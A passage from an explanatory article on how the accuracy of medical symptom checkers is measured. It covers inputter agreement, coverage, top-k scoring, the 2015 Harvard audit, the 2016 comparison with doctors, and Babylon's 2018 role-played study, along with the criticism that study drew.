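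The 2015 Harvard study found a much higher kappa of 0.9. Meczner and colleagues note that the Harvard team checked agreement on only a sample of its cases, and that its inputters may have followed instructions like those of the strict group.

Jungmann and colleagues studied users' expertise instead. Two psychotherapists, two psychology students and two laypeople each read 20 textbook cases of mental disorders and entered them into Ada. The researchers compared Ada's top diagnosis with the textbook's, so the kappas below measure agreement with the textbook, not agreement between users.

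| Who entered the cases | 12 adult cases: correct on average | Kappa | 8 child and adolescent cases: correct on average | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapists | 9.5 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Psychology students | 7 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| Laypeople | 7.5 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.29 |

Ada did best with the psychotherapists and worst with laypeople entering children's cases. But the margins of error are wide because each group had only two people. On the adult cases, they run from 0.60 to 0.95 for the psychotherapists and from 0.39 to 0.80 for the laypeople. One of the psychotherapists was also the study's first author. The result is consistent with experts getting more out of an app, but it can't show how much more.

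### Rules, repeat entries and votes

*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* recommends that at least two people enter every case, that they choose "not sure" when the vignette lacks the information, and that researchers report how often the inputters agreed. A majority vote then decides which advice counts.

The "not sure" rule keeps testers from inventing facts, but some apps don't offer that option. Healthily's app required testers who reported a cough to say whether it was dry or productive, which some vignettes didn't specify. Under the rule, testers may also have to answer "not sure" about something any real patient would know. One of Meczner's vignettes mentioned multiple sexual partners but not whether the patient used protection, and all three testers reported unprotected sex. The researchers counted this as a departure from the vignette, corrected the text and ran the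 case again.

That case also shows the limits of voting, which removes one person's slip but not an assumption that everyone makes. Two inputters who disagree can't produce a majority, and three may give three different answers, as they did for the top condition in nine cases even in Meczner's strict group.

A majority vote can also make an app look more dependable than it is for one person using it once. If each user has a 60% chance of getting the right advice on a case, a majority of three independent users would get it about 65% of the time. Kopka and colleagues used a more lenient rule for their Reddit cases, counting an app as correct if any inputter succeeded. In Meczner's strict group, that rule would have raised accuracy from an average of 50.6% to 63.2%.

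Meczner and colleagues prefer to compare each log with the vignette, discard entries that don't match it, and repeat the case if none are left. This gave an accuracy of 56.1%. The method is laborious, and because it removes mistakes and misunderstandings by the people entering the cases, it measures the medical knowledge built into the software better than it measures the software's usefulness to the public.

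### Cases that a tool cannot assess

Sometimes there is no result to record, for instance because a tool accepts only adults and the patient is a child. The share of cases that a tool can assess at all is its coverage. Of the 23 tools in the 2015 Harvard study, 11 gave both diagnoses and triage advice, eight gave only diagnoses and four only triage advice, as Comstock reported in *Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*. That makes 19 diagnosing tools and 15 triaging tools, each with 45 cases to assess. Neither the Harvard team nor the 2020 team obtained a result for every combination:

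| Test | Tools × cases | Possible runs | Runs scored | Share scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, diagnosis | 19 × 45 | 855 | 770 | 90% |
| 2015, triage | 15 × 45 | 675 | 532 | 79% |
| 2020, diagnosis | 14 × 45 | 630 | 520 | 83% |
| 2020, triage | 22 × 45 | 990 | 796 | 80% |

Both teams calculated accuracy from the scored runs alone. Semigran and colleagues reported appropriate triage advice in 57% of the 532 evaluations, or about 303. That would be 45% of all 675 possible runs. Counting all possible runs would also lower the share in which the correct diagnosis came first, from 34% to about 31%.

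The choice of denominator matters most when it differs between the tools being compared. Given ten cases, four easy and six hard, a broad tool might assess all ten and get six right, including all four easy ones. A narrow tool might accept only the four easy cases and get three right.

| | Broad tool | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the cases it assessed | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
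| Correct among all ten cases | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Correct among the four cases both assessed | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The narrow tool leads only on the first measure, although the broad tool did better on every group of cases they shared. The missing runs in the 2015 data seem more evenly spread than this, at least by urgency. For the 11 tools that could recommend self-care, the team scored 130 runs on emergencies, 128 on non-emergencies and 127 on self-care cases, out of a possible 165 each. The missing cases may still have been harder or easier in other ways.

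An app that turns a parent away has given no advice rather than bad advice, so counting every missing run as an error would be too harsh. But someone choosing an app for a whole family needs to know how often that will happen, so *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* recommends that researchers report "comprehensiveness" alongside accuracy.

Coverage can vary widely. Gilbert (2020), of the company behind Ada, made it a main outcome in a comparison of eight apps on 200 vignettes. *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, from the same group, reports that some of the apps excluded up to half of potential users for being too young, too old or pregnant, while Ada suggested a condition for 99%. Reporting coverage suits a company whose app accepts nearly everyone. A company with a narrower app can avoid missing runs by testing it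 only on conditions it covers, as Babylon did in 2018.

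## How 23 symptom checkers and 234 doctors diagnosed the same 45 cases

After the inputter answers the last question, the symptom checker displays a list of conditions. The Harvard group judged these lists by three measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct condition is listed first. Top-3 and top-20 accuracy are the shares in which it is among the first three and the first twenty.

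Suppose that four invented tools assess the man with sudden flank pain, whose reference diagnosis is kidney stones:

| Tool | Its list | Place of kidney stones | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kidney stones, kidney infection, strained muscle | 1st | right | right | right |
| B | Strained muscle, kidney infection, kidney stones | 3rd | wrong | right | right |
| C | Twelve conditions, beginning with strained muscle, shingles and appendicitis | 9th | wrong | wrong | right |
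| D | Strained muscle, appendicitis, gallstones | not listed | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Across the four tools, top-1 accuracy is 25%, top-3 accuracy 50% and top-20 accuracy 75%. Tool C gets full credit for top-20 accuracy, although its user has to read eight wrong suggestions before the right one. A tool can also raise its score by listing more conditions. Two of the tools in the 2015 test listed as many as 99 conditions for some symptoms, Newsday reported, and the researchers doubted that patients would find this useful. Counting only the first 20 limits how much such lists can raise a tool's score.

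### What the 2015 audit found

*Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review by Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019), describes how the Harvard team found its symptom checkers. The team searched Apple's App Store and Google Play for "symptom checker" and "medical diagnosis" and screened the first 240 results. It then searched Google and Google Scholar for the same terms and screened the first 300. It kept free, public tools in English and excluded any that dealt with a single class of illness. This left 23 symptom checkers, 19 of which gave diagnoses.

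Those 19 put the correct condition first in 34% of 770 runs, among the first three in 51% and among the first twenty in 58%. In about 323 runs, the correct condition was not in the first twenty. When it was missing from the first three, it appeared between fourth and twentieth place only about one time in seven, so most of the failures were not due to poor ranking.

To allow for chance variation, Semigran and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 31% to 37% for top-1 accuracy and 55% to 62% for top-20. These are about as narrow as they would be if the 770 runs were separate tests. But the runs all used the same 45 cases, so a few unusually hard ones could lower nearly every tool's score. A different set of 45 cases might have moved the average by more than three points.

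### Which tool was best

Individual tools varied widely around the average. The best listed the correct condition first in about half of cases, and the least accurate did so in 5% to 20%, according to I.M. Matters' *Online symptom checkers lacked diagnostic and triage accuracy in simulated cases* (2015). Pharmacy Times' *Top 10 Symptom Checkers Online* ranks the leading tools by top-3 accuracy, which is how often the correct condition was among the first three listed. The table adds top-20 scores from Comstock and top-1 scores from Comstock, KFF Health News, and Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), who reviewed ten such studies in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*.

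| Tool | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symcat | – | 71% | – |
| Isabel | over 40% | 69% | 84% |
| AskMD | – | 68% | 75% |
| DocResponse | 50% | 67% | 72% |
| iTriage | – | 64% | 77% |
| Mayo Clinic | 17% | 59% | 76% |
| FamilyDoctor | – | 56% | – |
| Healthline | – | 53% | – |
| HMS Family Health Guide | – | 52% | – |
| WebMD | 36% | 51% | 62% |
| All 19 tools | 34% | 51% | 58% |

The best-performing symptom checker depended on the measure. DocResponse most often listed the correct diagnosis first, Symcat most often included it in the top three, and Isabel most often included it in the top 20. The Mayo Clinic's tool was among the worst at listing the correct diagnosis first but among the best at including it somewhere in its list.

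The order of a symptom checker's list can mean little. The Mayo Clinic's tool put the correct diagnosis first in 17% of cases and in its first three suggestions in 59%. Shuffling those three at random would have put it first in about 20% (a third of 59%). John Wilkinson, a doctor who works on the tool, told KFF Health News that they were only trying to include the correct diagnosis most of the time. Isabel's maker likewise says that it deliberately does not rank the list for the individual patient. Isabel's order was still better than random, with the correct diagnosis first in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 23% expected from shuffling its first three suggestions.

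Small differences in the table mean little, because with 45 cases a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Symcat's lead over iTriage amounts to about three cases. Scores also depend on which cases are used. Wallace and colleagues found that WebMD's top-1 accuracy ranged from 3% for emergency patients with hepatitis C to 53% on a set of vignettes that included conditions specific to Australia.

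It's not clear why some tools did so much better than others. Ownership doesn't explain it, since Comstock reports that tools from governments, insurers, healthcare providers and private companies diagnosed about equally well. Jason Maude, Isabel's co-founder, credited Isabel's free-text entry. Isabel Healthcare's *BMJ Symptom Checkers study* (2015) also cites the large differences in how many conditions the tools cover. Both explanations are plausible, and a tool can't name a condition it doesn't include. But the tools differed in many ways at once, so the audit can't separate one cause from another.

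### The doctors' turn

In 2015, the researchers had no doctors' scores on the same cases, so they cited a general belief that doctors' diagnoses are right 85% to 90% of the time, but noted that doctors had done worse in some vignette studies. That estimate was a poor comparison for a test on short written histories.

The 2016 letter compared doctors and symptom checkers directly. Its doctors used Human Dx, which then had more than 2,700 doctors and trainees in over 40 countries, according to AuntMinnie's *Doctors beat computers in head-to-head diagnostic test* (2016). (The article mistakenly describes Human Dx as the symptom checker that lost.) The researchers distributed the 45 cases on Human Dx without telling the doctors which ones belonged to a study, as AJMC reports, so the doctors had no reason to try harder on those cases.

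At least 20 doctors diagnosed each case, and each doctor typed in up to three diagnoses, the most likely first. That makes at least 900 answers from 234 doctors, or roughly four each, so the result measures how the doctors did as a group, not how a typical doctor would do on all 45 cases. Because the answers were free text, two physicians read them and independently decided whether the correct diagnosis was listed first or among the first three, according to Healthcare Innovation. For example, "renal colic" and "nephrolithiasis" could both be correct for the man with kidney stones.

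The researchers compared the doctors' answers with the symptom checkers' results from 2015 and did not run the checkers again. The table uses AJMC's figures except in two rows. The low-urgency row comes from HealthDay, and the common-conditions row, in whole numbers, comes from Fierce Healthcare's *In face-off, human doctors more accurate than symptom checker apps*.

| | Doctors | Symptom checkers | Gap in points |
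|---|---|---|---|
| Correct condition among the first three, all cases | 84.3% | 51.2% | 33 |
| Correct condition first, all cases | 72.1% | 34.0% | 38 |
| First, most urgent cases | 79.1% | 24.3% | 55 |
| First, least urgent cases | 65.3% | 40.5% | 25 |
| First, uncommon conditions | 75.5% | 28.1% | 47 |
| First, common conditions | 70% | 38% | 32 |

A condition counted as uncommon if it accounted for less than 0.3% of outpatient visits in the United States in 2009 and 2010. Of the 45 cases, 19 were uncommon and 26 were common. For the 15 cases of medium urgency, the overall scores imply about 72% for doctors and 37% for symptom checkers, if each level of urgency carried equal weight.

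The doctors did better than the symptom checkers in every category, and the gap was wider than the top-1 and top-3 scores alone show. The symptom checkers included the correct condition in their first twenty diagnoses in 58% of runs, which is less often than the doctors listed it first.

Harvard Medical School said in its summary that the doctors still made errors in about 15% of cases, which AuntMinnie called in line with earlier estimates of doctors' accuracy. That 15% includes only cases where none of a doctor's three diagnoses was correct. In the headline comparison, which used only the first diagnosis, the doctors were wrong in 28% of cases.

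### Why emergencies widened the gap

The doctors did better on emergencies and uncommon conditions than on common, mild complaints. Andrew Fine of Boston Children's Hospital, who was not involved in the study, offered an explanation in Doyle (2016), *Doctors Beat Online Symptom Checkers in Diagnosis Contest*. He said medical schools teach students to consider rare and life-threatening diseases, and the national board exams test whether they can spot diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

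The same training can produce errors on mild cases. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* reports that three other physicians, given what appears to be the same 45 cases, sometimes chose too serious a diagnosis for the self-care cases. For example, they diagnosed recurrent mouth ulcers as Behçet disease, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and constipation as intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Mild illnesses such as a cold and sinusitis can also be hard to tell apart because they share many symptoms.

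Symptom checkers had the opposite pattern, which for some of them may be partly a result of sound design. A program that uses Bayes' rule favours common diseases, which is why acid reflux ranked above a heart attack in the earlier example of chest pressure and sweating. If the vignette's correct answer is a heart attack, the program is marked wrong, even if its ranking would be right for most people with those symptoms. A doctor who solves cases for practice may have learned to expect the heart attack.

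The choice of cases therefore probably made the gap larger than it would be among ordinary users, but it can't account for most of the gap. On the common conditions alone, where a preference for common diseases should help the symptom checkers, the doctors still led 70% to 38%.

### Isabel's reply

Sixteen days after the letter appeared, Maude answered it in Isabel Healthcare's *5 Reasons Why Symptom Checkers Will Never Replace Doctors* (2016). His main complaint was that nobody had proposed replacing doctors. He argued that symptom checkers help patients make sense of their symptoms and talk to their doctors, so a contest between the two was "at worst, pointless". His company had welcomed the 2015 audit, in which its tool had the highest top-20 score, though it objected that the cases were too clinical.

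The Harvard researchers had already raised part of Maude's objection in 2015. They wrote that a visit to a doctor might be the wrong comparison, because people probably use symptom checkers for quick guidance rather than a definitive diagnosis. This objection affects how useful the comparison is, but it doesn't change the results. People who use a symptom checker have good reason to want to know that doctors given the same history would be right about twice as often.

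Maude also distinguished symptom checkers for the public from the diagnostic software that his company sells to professionals. The letter tested only symptom checkers for the public, so its result does not apply to computer diagnosis in general. It acknowledged that other diagnostic software might do better.

One of his complaints, that having 20 physicians on each case gave the doctors a much larger pool of answers, is mistaken. The researchers reported the share of doctors' answers that were correct, and averaging more answers makes that share more precise but not higher. A larger pool would have helped the doctors if they had voted, or if a case had counted as solved when any of them got it right. The symptom checkers' pool was also nearly as large, with about 17 results per case.

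### The average and the best tool

Maude had a stronger case when he objected to comparing doctors with "the average of a mixed bag" of tools. Doctors' lead in listing the correct diagnosis first shrinks from 38 points to 22 if they are compared with DocResponse instead of the average. Their lead in listing it among the top three shrinks from 33 points to 13 if they are compared with Symcat, which scored 71%.

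That overcorrects, because the best score among many is partly luck. If all 19 tools had the same 34% chance of getting any case right, the best of them would typically score about 47% on 45 cases and the worst about 21%, by chance alone. DocResponse's 50% is not far above that range, while the worst tool's 5% is far below it, so the audit gives better evidence that some tools were bad than that any one was especially good.

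Doctors vary too, so the fair comparison for the best symptom checker is with the best doctor. How useful that comparison is depends on what a person knows when choosing a tool. Before the audit, users had little way of telling which tool was most accurate, and many presumably chose a familiar one. WebMD, one of the best known, scored 36%, close to the average.

Harvard's announcement and most news reports compare the doctors with 23 symptom checkers. The correct number is 19, which Mehrotra gives in *Technology May Help Physicians Improve the Art of Medical Diagnosis*, an interview about the letter. The mistake does not affect the gap between doctors and symptom checkers, because none of the 770 runs came from the four triage-only tools. Counting the missing runs as failures would widen the gap by about three percentage points.

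### Who the doctors were

The doctors had chosen to use a platform for solving cases, so they were probably keener on diagnosis than most of their colleagues, and they had more practice with written cases. The letter acknowledged that users of Human Dx might not represent doctors in general. This bias favours the doctors, but to explain the result it would have to account for more than half of their correct answers. The GPT-4 study also makes such a large bias unlikely, because it credits three physicians with 8 to 22 years of experience with the right main diagnosis in 41 of the 45 cases.

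The large share of trainees might also have lowered the doctors' score, though probably not by much, since trainees did about as well as senior doctors. If years of practice made no difference, the cases probably tested mostly what doctors know when they leave medical school, and much less of what they learn from seeing patients.

The other feature is the doctors' specialty. Most had trained in internal medicine, which in the United States means the care of adults, but the 45 cases included children, one of them a boy with conjunctivitis. Paediatricians and family doctors might have done better on such cases, which would have widened the gap between doctors and symptom checkers.

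One of the letter's four authors, Shantanu Nundy, worked for the Human Diagnosis Project. This conflict of interest would most obviously matter in the scoring, because the two physicians who read the answers had to decide whether a near miss counted. Generous marking could have added a few points to the doctors' score, but it is unlikely to explain the whole top-1 gap. For that, the physicians would have had to wrongly accept 38 of every 100 answers, more than half of those they counted as correct.

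### Reading a case and being asked about it

Doctors and symptom checkers did not receive the cases in the same way, and this is the hardest objection to settle. The doctors read the whole history at once, in the clinical language they had trained in. A symptom checker received only what the inputter entered in answer to its questions. If it never asked whether the man with flank pain had been vomiting, it did not receive that fact. A written case also contains hints that an app can't use. The case writer has already left out most irrelevant details, so a doctor can assume that each remaining detail is probably there for a reason.

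Maude also complained about the data entry. People without clinical training had to turn the doctors' prose into input for tools that all worked differently. He added that software like Isabel, which matches text statistically, would completely misinterpret negative findings. If someone types "no fever", such a program may treat it as a mention of fever. He doubted that real patients would say which symptoms they don't have without being asked.

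These problems lowered the symptom checkers' scores by an unknown amount, but the 13-point spread in top-1 accuracy between Healthily's strict inputters gives a rough idea of how much. Adding 13 points would raise the 2015 average to 47% and DocResponse's score to 63%, both still well below the doctors' 72%. The gap closes only in the most favourable case, Symcat's top-3 accuracy, which would rise to 84%, level with the doctors. That case takes the score of the best of 19 tools at face value and assumes that its inputter lowered it by the full 13 points.

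Isabel lets users type in their symptoms, so it depends much less than other tools on asking the right questions, and the person entering a case can give it most of what a doctor reads. Even so, it listed the correct condition among its first three suggestions in only 69% of cases, 15 points behind the doctors, though some of that gap may come from misread negatives. On this evidence, doctors' fuller access to the case could explain a good part of their lead over the better tools, but not their lead over the average tool.

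Even with the missing facts restored, the test would not be entirely fair. Symptom checkers and doctors both have to find out what is wrong by asking questions, and an app that doesn't ask about vomiting is worse for its users than one that does. On Human Dx, the vignette's author had already gathered the facts for the doctors. In a clinic, doctors have to get the story from someone who may be vague, frightened or in a hurry, which would probably lower their score. They can also examine the patient and order tests, which would raise it.

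The 2016 comparison therefore gives good evidence that doctors were much better than the symptom checkers of 2015 at naming a condition from a written history. Chambers and colleagues, who reviewed the wider literature, rated the evidence that symptom checkers diagnose less accurately than health professionals as relatively strong, but warned that much of it came from vignettes or from groups that did not represent typical patients. The 2016 comparison did not test how well doctors would do if they had to ask for the history themselves, which Babylon tested in 2018.

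## Babylon's 2018 study with role-played consultations

Razzaki and colleagues objected to the 2016 Harvard comparison because its doctors did not have to take a history. In June 2018, Babylon ran a test in which doctors and software both had to question the patient.

### How the consultations worked

Babylon modelled its test on the objective structured clinical examination, which medical schools use to assess students with role-played patients. The study ran in four rounds on consecutive days, with up to four mock patients and four doctors in each round. Each mock patient presented one vignette separately to each doctor and to Babylon's chatbot before starting the next. After every consultation, the team recorded the possible conditions and the triage advice.

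GPs played the patients. Some of them worked for Babylon, but none had helped develop the software. The company had used actors in 2016, but this time it accepted some loss of realism so that the people playing patients would interpret the vignettes accurately. The seven doctors were also GPs, whom Babylon had hired as locums, or temporary staff, for the experiment.

The doctors picked their diagnoses from the list of conditions in Babylon's software instead of writing them in their own words, so that a judge who later compared the answers could not recognise a human by the phrasing. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledge that this could have helped or hurt the doctors. The list always included the correct condition, which a doctor who was unsure of the diagnosis might recognise. But it included no skin conditions, so a doctor who also wanted to mention eczema could not.

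The role-played consultations included history-taking, but the results do not show how well the software took a history. During development, Babylon ran its practice vignettes in two ways, giving the software either every fact in the vignette or only the facts the chatbot asked for. The gap between the two scores shows how much poor questioning lowers the software's score. Razzaki and colleagues report only one set of scores for the 100 test cases, so the gap for those cases is unknown.

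### Recall, precision and F1

The study scored the lists of conditions with two measures that pull against each other. Recall is the share of cases in which the correct condition appears anywhere in the list. Precision is the share of listed conditions that are correct. Each vignette had one correct condition, so a list of four that includes it has a precision of 25%, and a list that misses it has a precision of 0%. The F1 score combines the two measures in a type of average that stays low if either is low:

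F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose two doctors each see ten patients. The first names a single condition every time and is right six times, for a recall of 60%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 60%. The second names four conditions every time and includes the right one nine times, for a recall of 90%, a precision of 22.5% and an F1 of 36%. The first doctor has a much higher F1 score despite missing four conditions, when the second missed only one. F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, which would be a poor choice if one of the missed conditions was meningitis.

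Babylon's results were as follows:

| | Cases | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 47 | 80.9% | 42.9% | 56.1% |
| Doctor B | 78 | 64.1% | 36.8% | 46.7% |
| Doctor C | 48 | 93.8% | 53.5% | 68.1% |
| Doctor D | 51 | 84.3% | 38.1% | 52.5% |
| Doctor E | 70 | 90.0% | 33.9% | 49.2% |
| Doctor F | 51 | 90.2% | 43.3% | 58.5% |
| Doctor G | 51 | 84.3% | 56.5% | 67.7% |
| Doctors' average | – | 83.9% | 43.6% | 57.0% |
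| Babylon's software | 100 | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |

The software was about four points behind the average doctor in recall and less than a point ahead in precision and F1. The precision scores suggest that lists typically contained around two conditions. Doctor E had higher recall than Doctor G but much lower precision, probably because Doctor E listed more conditions. The software displays a condition only if the combination of its probability and severity passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold lengthens the list, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Babylon had set the threshold using separate training cases.

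None of these measures depends on the order of the list. Razzaki and colleagues do not report top-1 accuracy, the main measure in the Harvard letter, for their 100 cases.

### Three raters and one weak doctor

Recall does not show whether the rest of a list makes sense. Babylon therefore asked Benjamin White, the outside judge, and two of its own GPs to rate every list as poor, okay, good or excellent. They saw the lists in random order, and White did not know which came from the software. A poor list was one that omitted the most important conditions, for example, or included conditions that had nothing to do with the symptoms. The table shows how many lists each rater found at least okay:

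| Rater | Babylon's software | Doctors' average | Range among the seven doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0% | 90.4% | 78.2–97.9% |
| Babylon's GP 1 | 52.0% | 84.0% | 76.9–93.8% |
| Babylon's GP 2 | 53.0% | 71.1% | 51.3–82.4% |

Razzaki and colleagues concluded that White and GP 2 had found the software's lists comparable to the doctors', because its scores fell within the doctors' range. The scores fell within that range only because of Doctor B, whom all three raters scored lowest among the doctors. Every rater scored each of the other six doctors higher than the software.

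Babylon's own GPs rated its software more harshly than the outside judge did, and they rated many lists as poor even though those lists included the correct condition. The software missed the correct condition in 20 cases, but GP 1 rated 48 of its lists as poor, so at least 28 of those contained the correct condition.

Razzaki and colleagues suspected that the two GPs disliked long lists. They reran the software at a setting with higher precision and lower recall, and both GPs' ratings improved markedly. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledged they had too little data to test it. Babylon also tried the new setting after seeing the first ratings, while the doctors had no such chance to adjust their lists.

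### The Harvard cases in a role-play

Babylon repeated the procedure with 30 of the 45 Harvard cases and three doctors, and this time it did report whether the correct condition came first. The 2015 and 2016 results are included for comparison:

| | Cases | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon's software | 30 | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Babylon's three doctors, on average | 30 | 75.3% | 90.3% |
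| Harvard letter's doctors | 45 | 72.1% | 84.3% |
| Symptom checkers of 2015 | 45 | 34.0% | 51.2% |

Babylon's doctors put the correct condition first more often than its software did, but the software included it in the top three more often. Each difference amounts to fewer than two cases out of 30, so neither is good evidence that the doctors or the software were better.

Babylon's doctors had to ask for the history that the Harvard doctors could read in full, yet they did slightly better. If reading a complete history had helped the Harvard doctors much, Babylon's doctors should have done worse. But Babylon's doctors also had a menu of conditions, their patients were easier to question because other GPs played them, and the 15 omitted cases may have been harder. Although this makes the evidence weak, it doesn't support Babylon's argument that the doctors' 2016 results were inflated because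 they didn't have to take a history.

### The exam score

Babylon presented its results on 27 June 2018 in a livestream from the Royal College of Physicians in London, starting with its software's exam score. According to the press release, Babylon Health's *Babylon AI Achieves Equivalent Accuracy With Human Doctors in Global Healthcare First* (2018), the software had scored 81% on relevant parts of the Membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners (MRCGP) exam, the final test for trainee GPs. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. Ali Parsa, Babylon's founder and chief executive, told Digital Health News for *Babylon Health says AI abilities 'on par with human doctors'* (2018) that it was incredible for a machine to "pass this with flying colours in its first go".

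The Royal College of General Practitioners does not publish past papers, so Babylon tested its software on practice material for two parts of the college's exam. For the Applied Knowledge Test, Babylon gave the software all the facts in 15 cases from the college's self-test website, and the software's first three suggestions included the correct condition in 13 (86.7%). For the Clinical Skills Assessment, in which candidates take a history, Babylon used 36 cases from revision books. It gave the software the main complaint and then only the facts that the software would have asked about, and the software succeeded in 27 cases (75.0%).

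The press release does not include the calculation behind the 81%, but the unweighted mean of 86.7% and 75.0% is 80.8%, which gives the 15 cases as much weight as the 36. Pooling the cases gives 40 correct out of 51, or 78%. With so few cases, the 95% interval around 78% runs from about 65% to 88%, so the result does not clearly exceed 72%, even taking Babylon's figures as given.

The comparison with 72% has bigger problems than the averaging. Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, pointed out in a review of the study that the software earned credit for having the right condition among three suggestions, whereas human candidates presumably had to give one answer. The pass mark also applied to the whole exam, which covers much more than diagnosis. Razzaki and colleagues say that the result does not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam, which is hard to reconcile with Parsa's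 "flying colours".

Some reports also presented the pass mark as the average doctor's score. Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is 'on par' with GPs* gave 72% as "the average mark for real-life doctors", and later coverage repeated the error. A pass mark is the minimum score needed to pass, and the average candidate may score well above it. Babylon's wording, "the average pass mark over the past five years for real-life doctors", was easy to misread.

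Martin Marshall, the college's vice chair, told Pulse that it was "dubious" to say the software had beaten the average candidate. He said the practice questions did not necessarily represent the range or standard of the real exam. Mobasher Butt, Babylon's medical director, who co-wrote the study, replied in a statement to MobiHealthNews that the questions had exactly the same format as the exam and that the college had set the pass mark itself. He complained that the college had criticized the paper hours before it was available, and accused the college of defending a "financially self-interested status quo". Butt's reply does not address Marshall's point about difficulty, because practice questions can have the same format as the exam and still be easier.

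### How 80% became 98%

The press release also reported that the software was 98% accurate on the conditions seen most often in primary care, while the doctors' accuracy ranged from 52% to 99%. These figures come from the same 100 cases, not from a separate test on common illnesses. Razzaki and colleagues reweighted each case by how many people develop its condition in a year, which raised the software's recall from 80.0% to 97.9%.

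Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 people get a certain cold each year, 2 get gallstones and 0.1 get a rare infection. If a program is tested on one case of each and recognises only the cold, it is right in one case out of three, or 33%. When each case is weighted by how many people get the condition each year, the program scores 100 out of 102.1, or 98%.

With weighting, a single case can greatly change a doctor's score. Doctor A missed one very common condition, so their recall fell from 80.9% to 52.0%. Doctor B, who had the lowest recall before weighting, rose from 64.1% to 86.5%. The software's precision rose from 44.4% to 83.3%, which suggests that it listed few conditions besides the correct one in the most heavily weighted cases.

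Weighting by frequency is reasonable, since most users have common conditions, but here one invented patient represents everyone with the same condition. If the hay fever patient in the published example counts for all hay fever, the result depends on recognising one man with textbook symptoms. The paper offers the weighted scores as an illustration and warns that a few vignettes strongly affect them, but the press release gives the 98% without that warning.

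The release also calls the seven doctors "highly-experienced" and quotes Parsa describing the software's advice as "on-par with top-rated practicing clinicians". The 2018 paper describes the doctors only as locum GPs who had not worked on the software. It does not report their experience or any ratings of their work.

### Babylon's critics and its replies

Coiera, of Macquarie University in Sydney, reviewed the paper on Twitter the day after the event and collected his comments in a blog post, *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018). He applauded Babylon for making its evaluation public but called the study "very preliminary and artificial". In November, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) wrote a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. Hamish Fraser and David Wong, both health informatics researchers, had tested several symptom checkers for *Wired UK* in 2017. Babylon's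 was the worst at identifying common illnesses, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*.

Coiera's most damaging charge was that Babylon had tested its software on cases for which it was "already trained". He compared this to reporting a program's performance on the data used to develop it. Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, replied that independent doctors had written the vignettes and that the company had not used them to train or adjust the software. If so, Coiera's comparison was wrong, because it is fair to test software on new cases of diseases it covers, just as it is fair to examine a medical student on diseases from the syllabus.

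Coiera was right, however, that every case involved a condition the software covered. The doctors could not similarly exclude conditions they were bad at diagnosing. Johri answered that the software covered the majority of conditions seen in British general practice. That still leaves an unknown share of patients whose conditions it could not identify. If they made up a tenth of users, a recall of 80% on the covered conditions would mean 72% across all users.

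Critics also questioned whether the people relaying the vignettes to the software might have helped it. Coiera suggested that GPs employed by Babylon might know what kind of input suited the chatbot, and that whoever entered a case might use medical knowledge to match it to the available options. The *Lancet* letter objected that doctors had entered the data instead of the intended lay users, as quoted in *How to Check the Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (2019). Johri replied that nobody in the role-play had developed or tested the software, so they could not have known what input suited it. This makes deliberate or practised help less likely, but a GP who recognises the condition can still steer the answers toward it without having seen the software before.

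Coiera also criticised the use of a single independent judge alongside two employees, but the employees rated their company's software much lower than White did. The letter's complaint that the three raters disagreed widely is more serious, because the conclusion depends on which of them is right. White's ratings put the software 7 points behind the average doctor, while GP 1's put it 32 points behind. Razzaki and colleagues had acknowledged the disagreement and suggested that there may be no adequate reference answer for a whole list of conditions.

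### Removing Doctor B

Both Coiera and the *Lancet* letter argued that one doctor's poor performance had tilted the comparison in Babylon's favour. Taking Doctor B out of the averages gives:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon's software | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| All seven doctors | 83.9% | 43.6% | 57.0% |
| Six doctors, without Doctor B | 87.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |

The doctors now lead on all three measures, as Coiera said, although their lead in precision is only 0.3 points. In Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018), Johri replied that all the doctors were registered and regularly saw patients, and that even without Doctor B the software performed similarly to Doctors A and D. Both statements fit the results, but Doctor A, who had the lowest recall of the remaining six, still scored slightly higher on it than the software.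 The software would rank in the middle of the group only in precision and F1.

Leaving out a doctor because of a bad score can also bias the comparison, since some practising GPs are worse at diagnosis than others. Seven doctors are too few to show whether Doctor B's score was a fluke or typical of one GP in seven. Coiera asked for the doctors' ages, training and experience, which might have helped to explain the score. The best solution is to keep Doctor B in the average and report how uncertain the average is.

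Coiera was also puzzled by the uneven numbers of cases. The study described four rounds with up to four patients and four doctors, which he took to mean at most 16 cases each. He could not see how the software had assessed 100 cases and most doctors about 50. But each "patient" worked through many vignettes per round. The doctors' cases add up to 396, or almost four doctors for each of the 100 vignettes. Their individual totals would fit a schedule in which five doctors worked two rounds and two doctors, B and E, worked three.

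That arrangement largely addresses his worry that only the software might have been given easy cases. The doctors still aren't comparable with one another, because they saw different sets of patients, and Doctor B's cases may have been harder.

### The 15 missing Harvard cases

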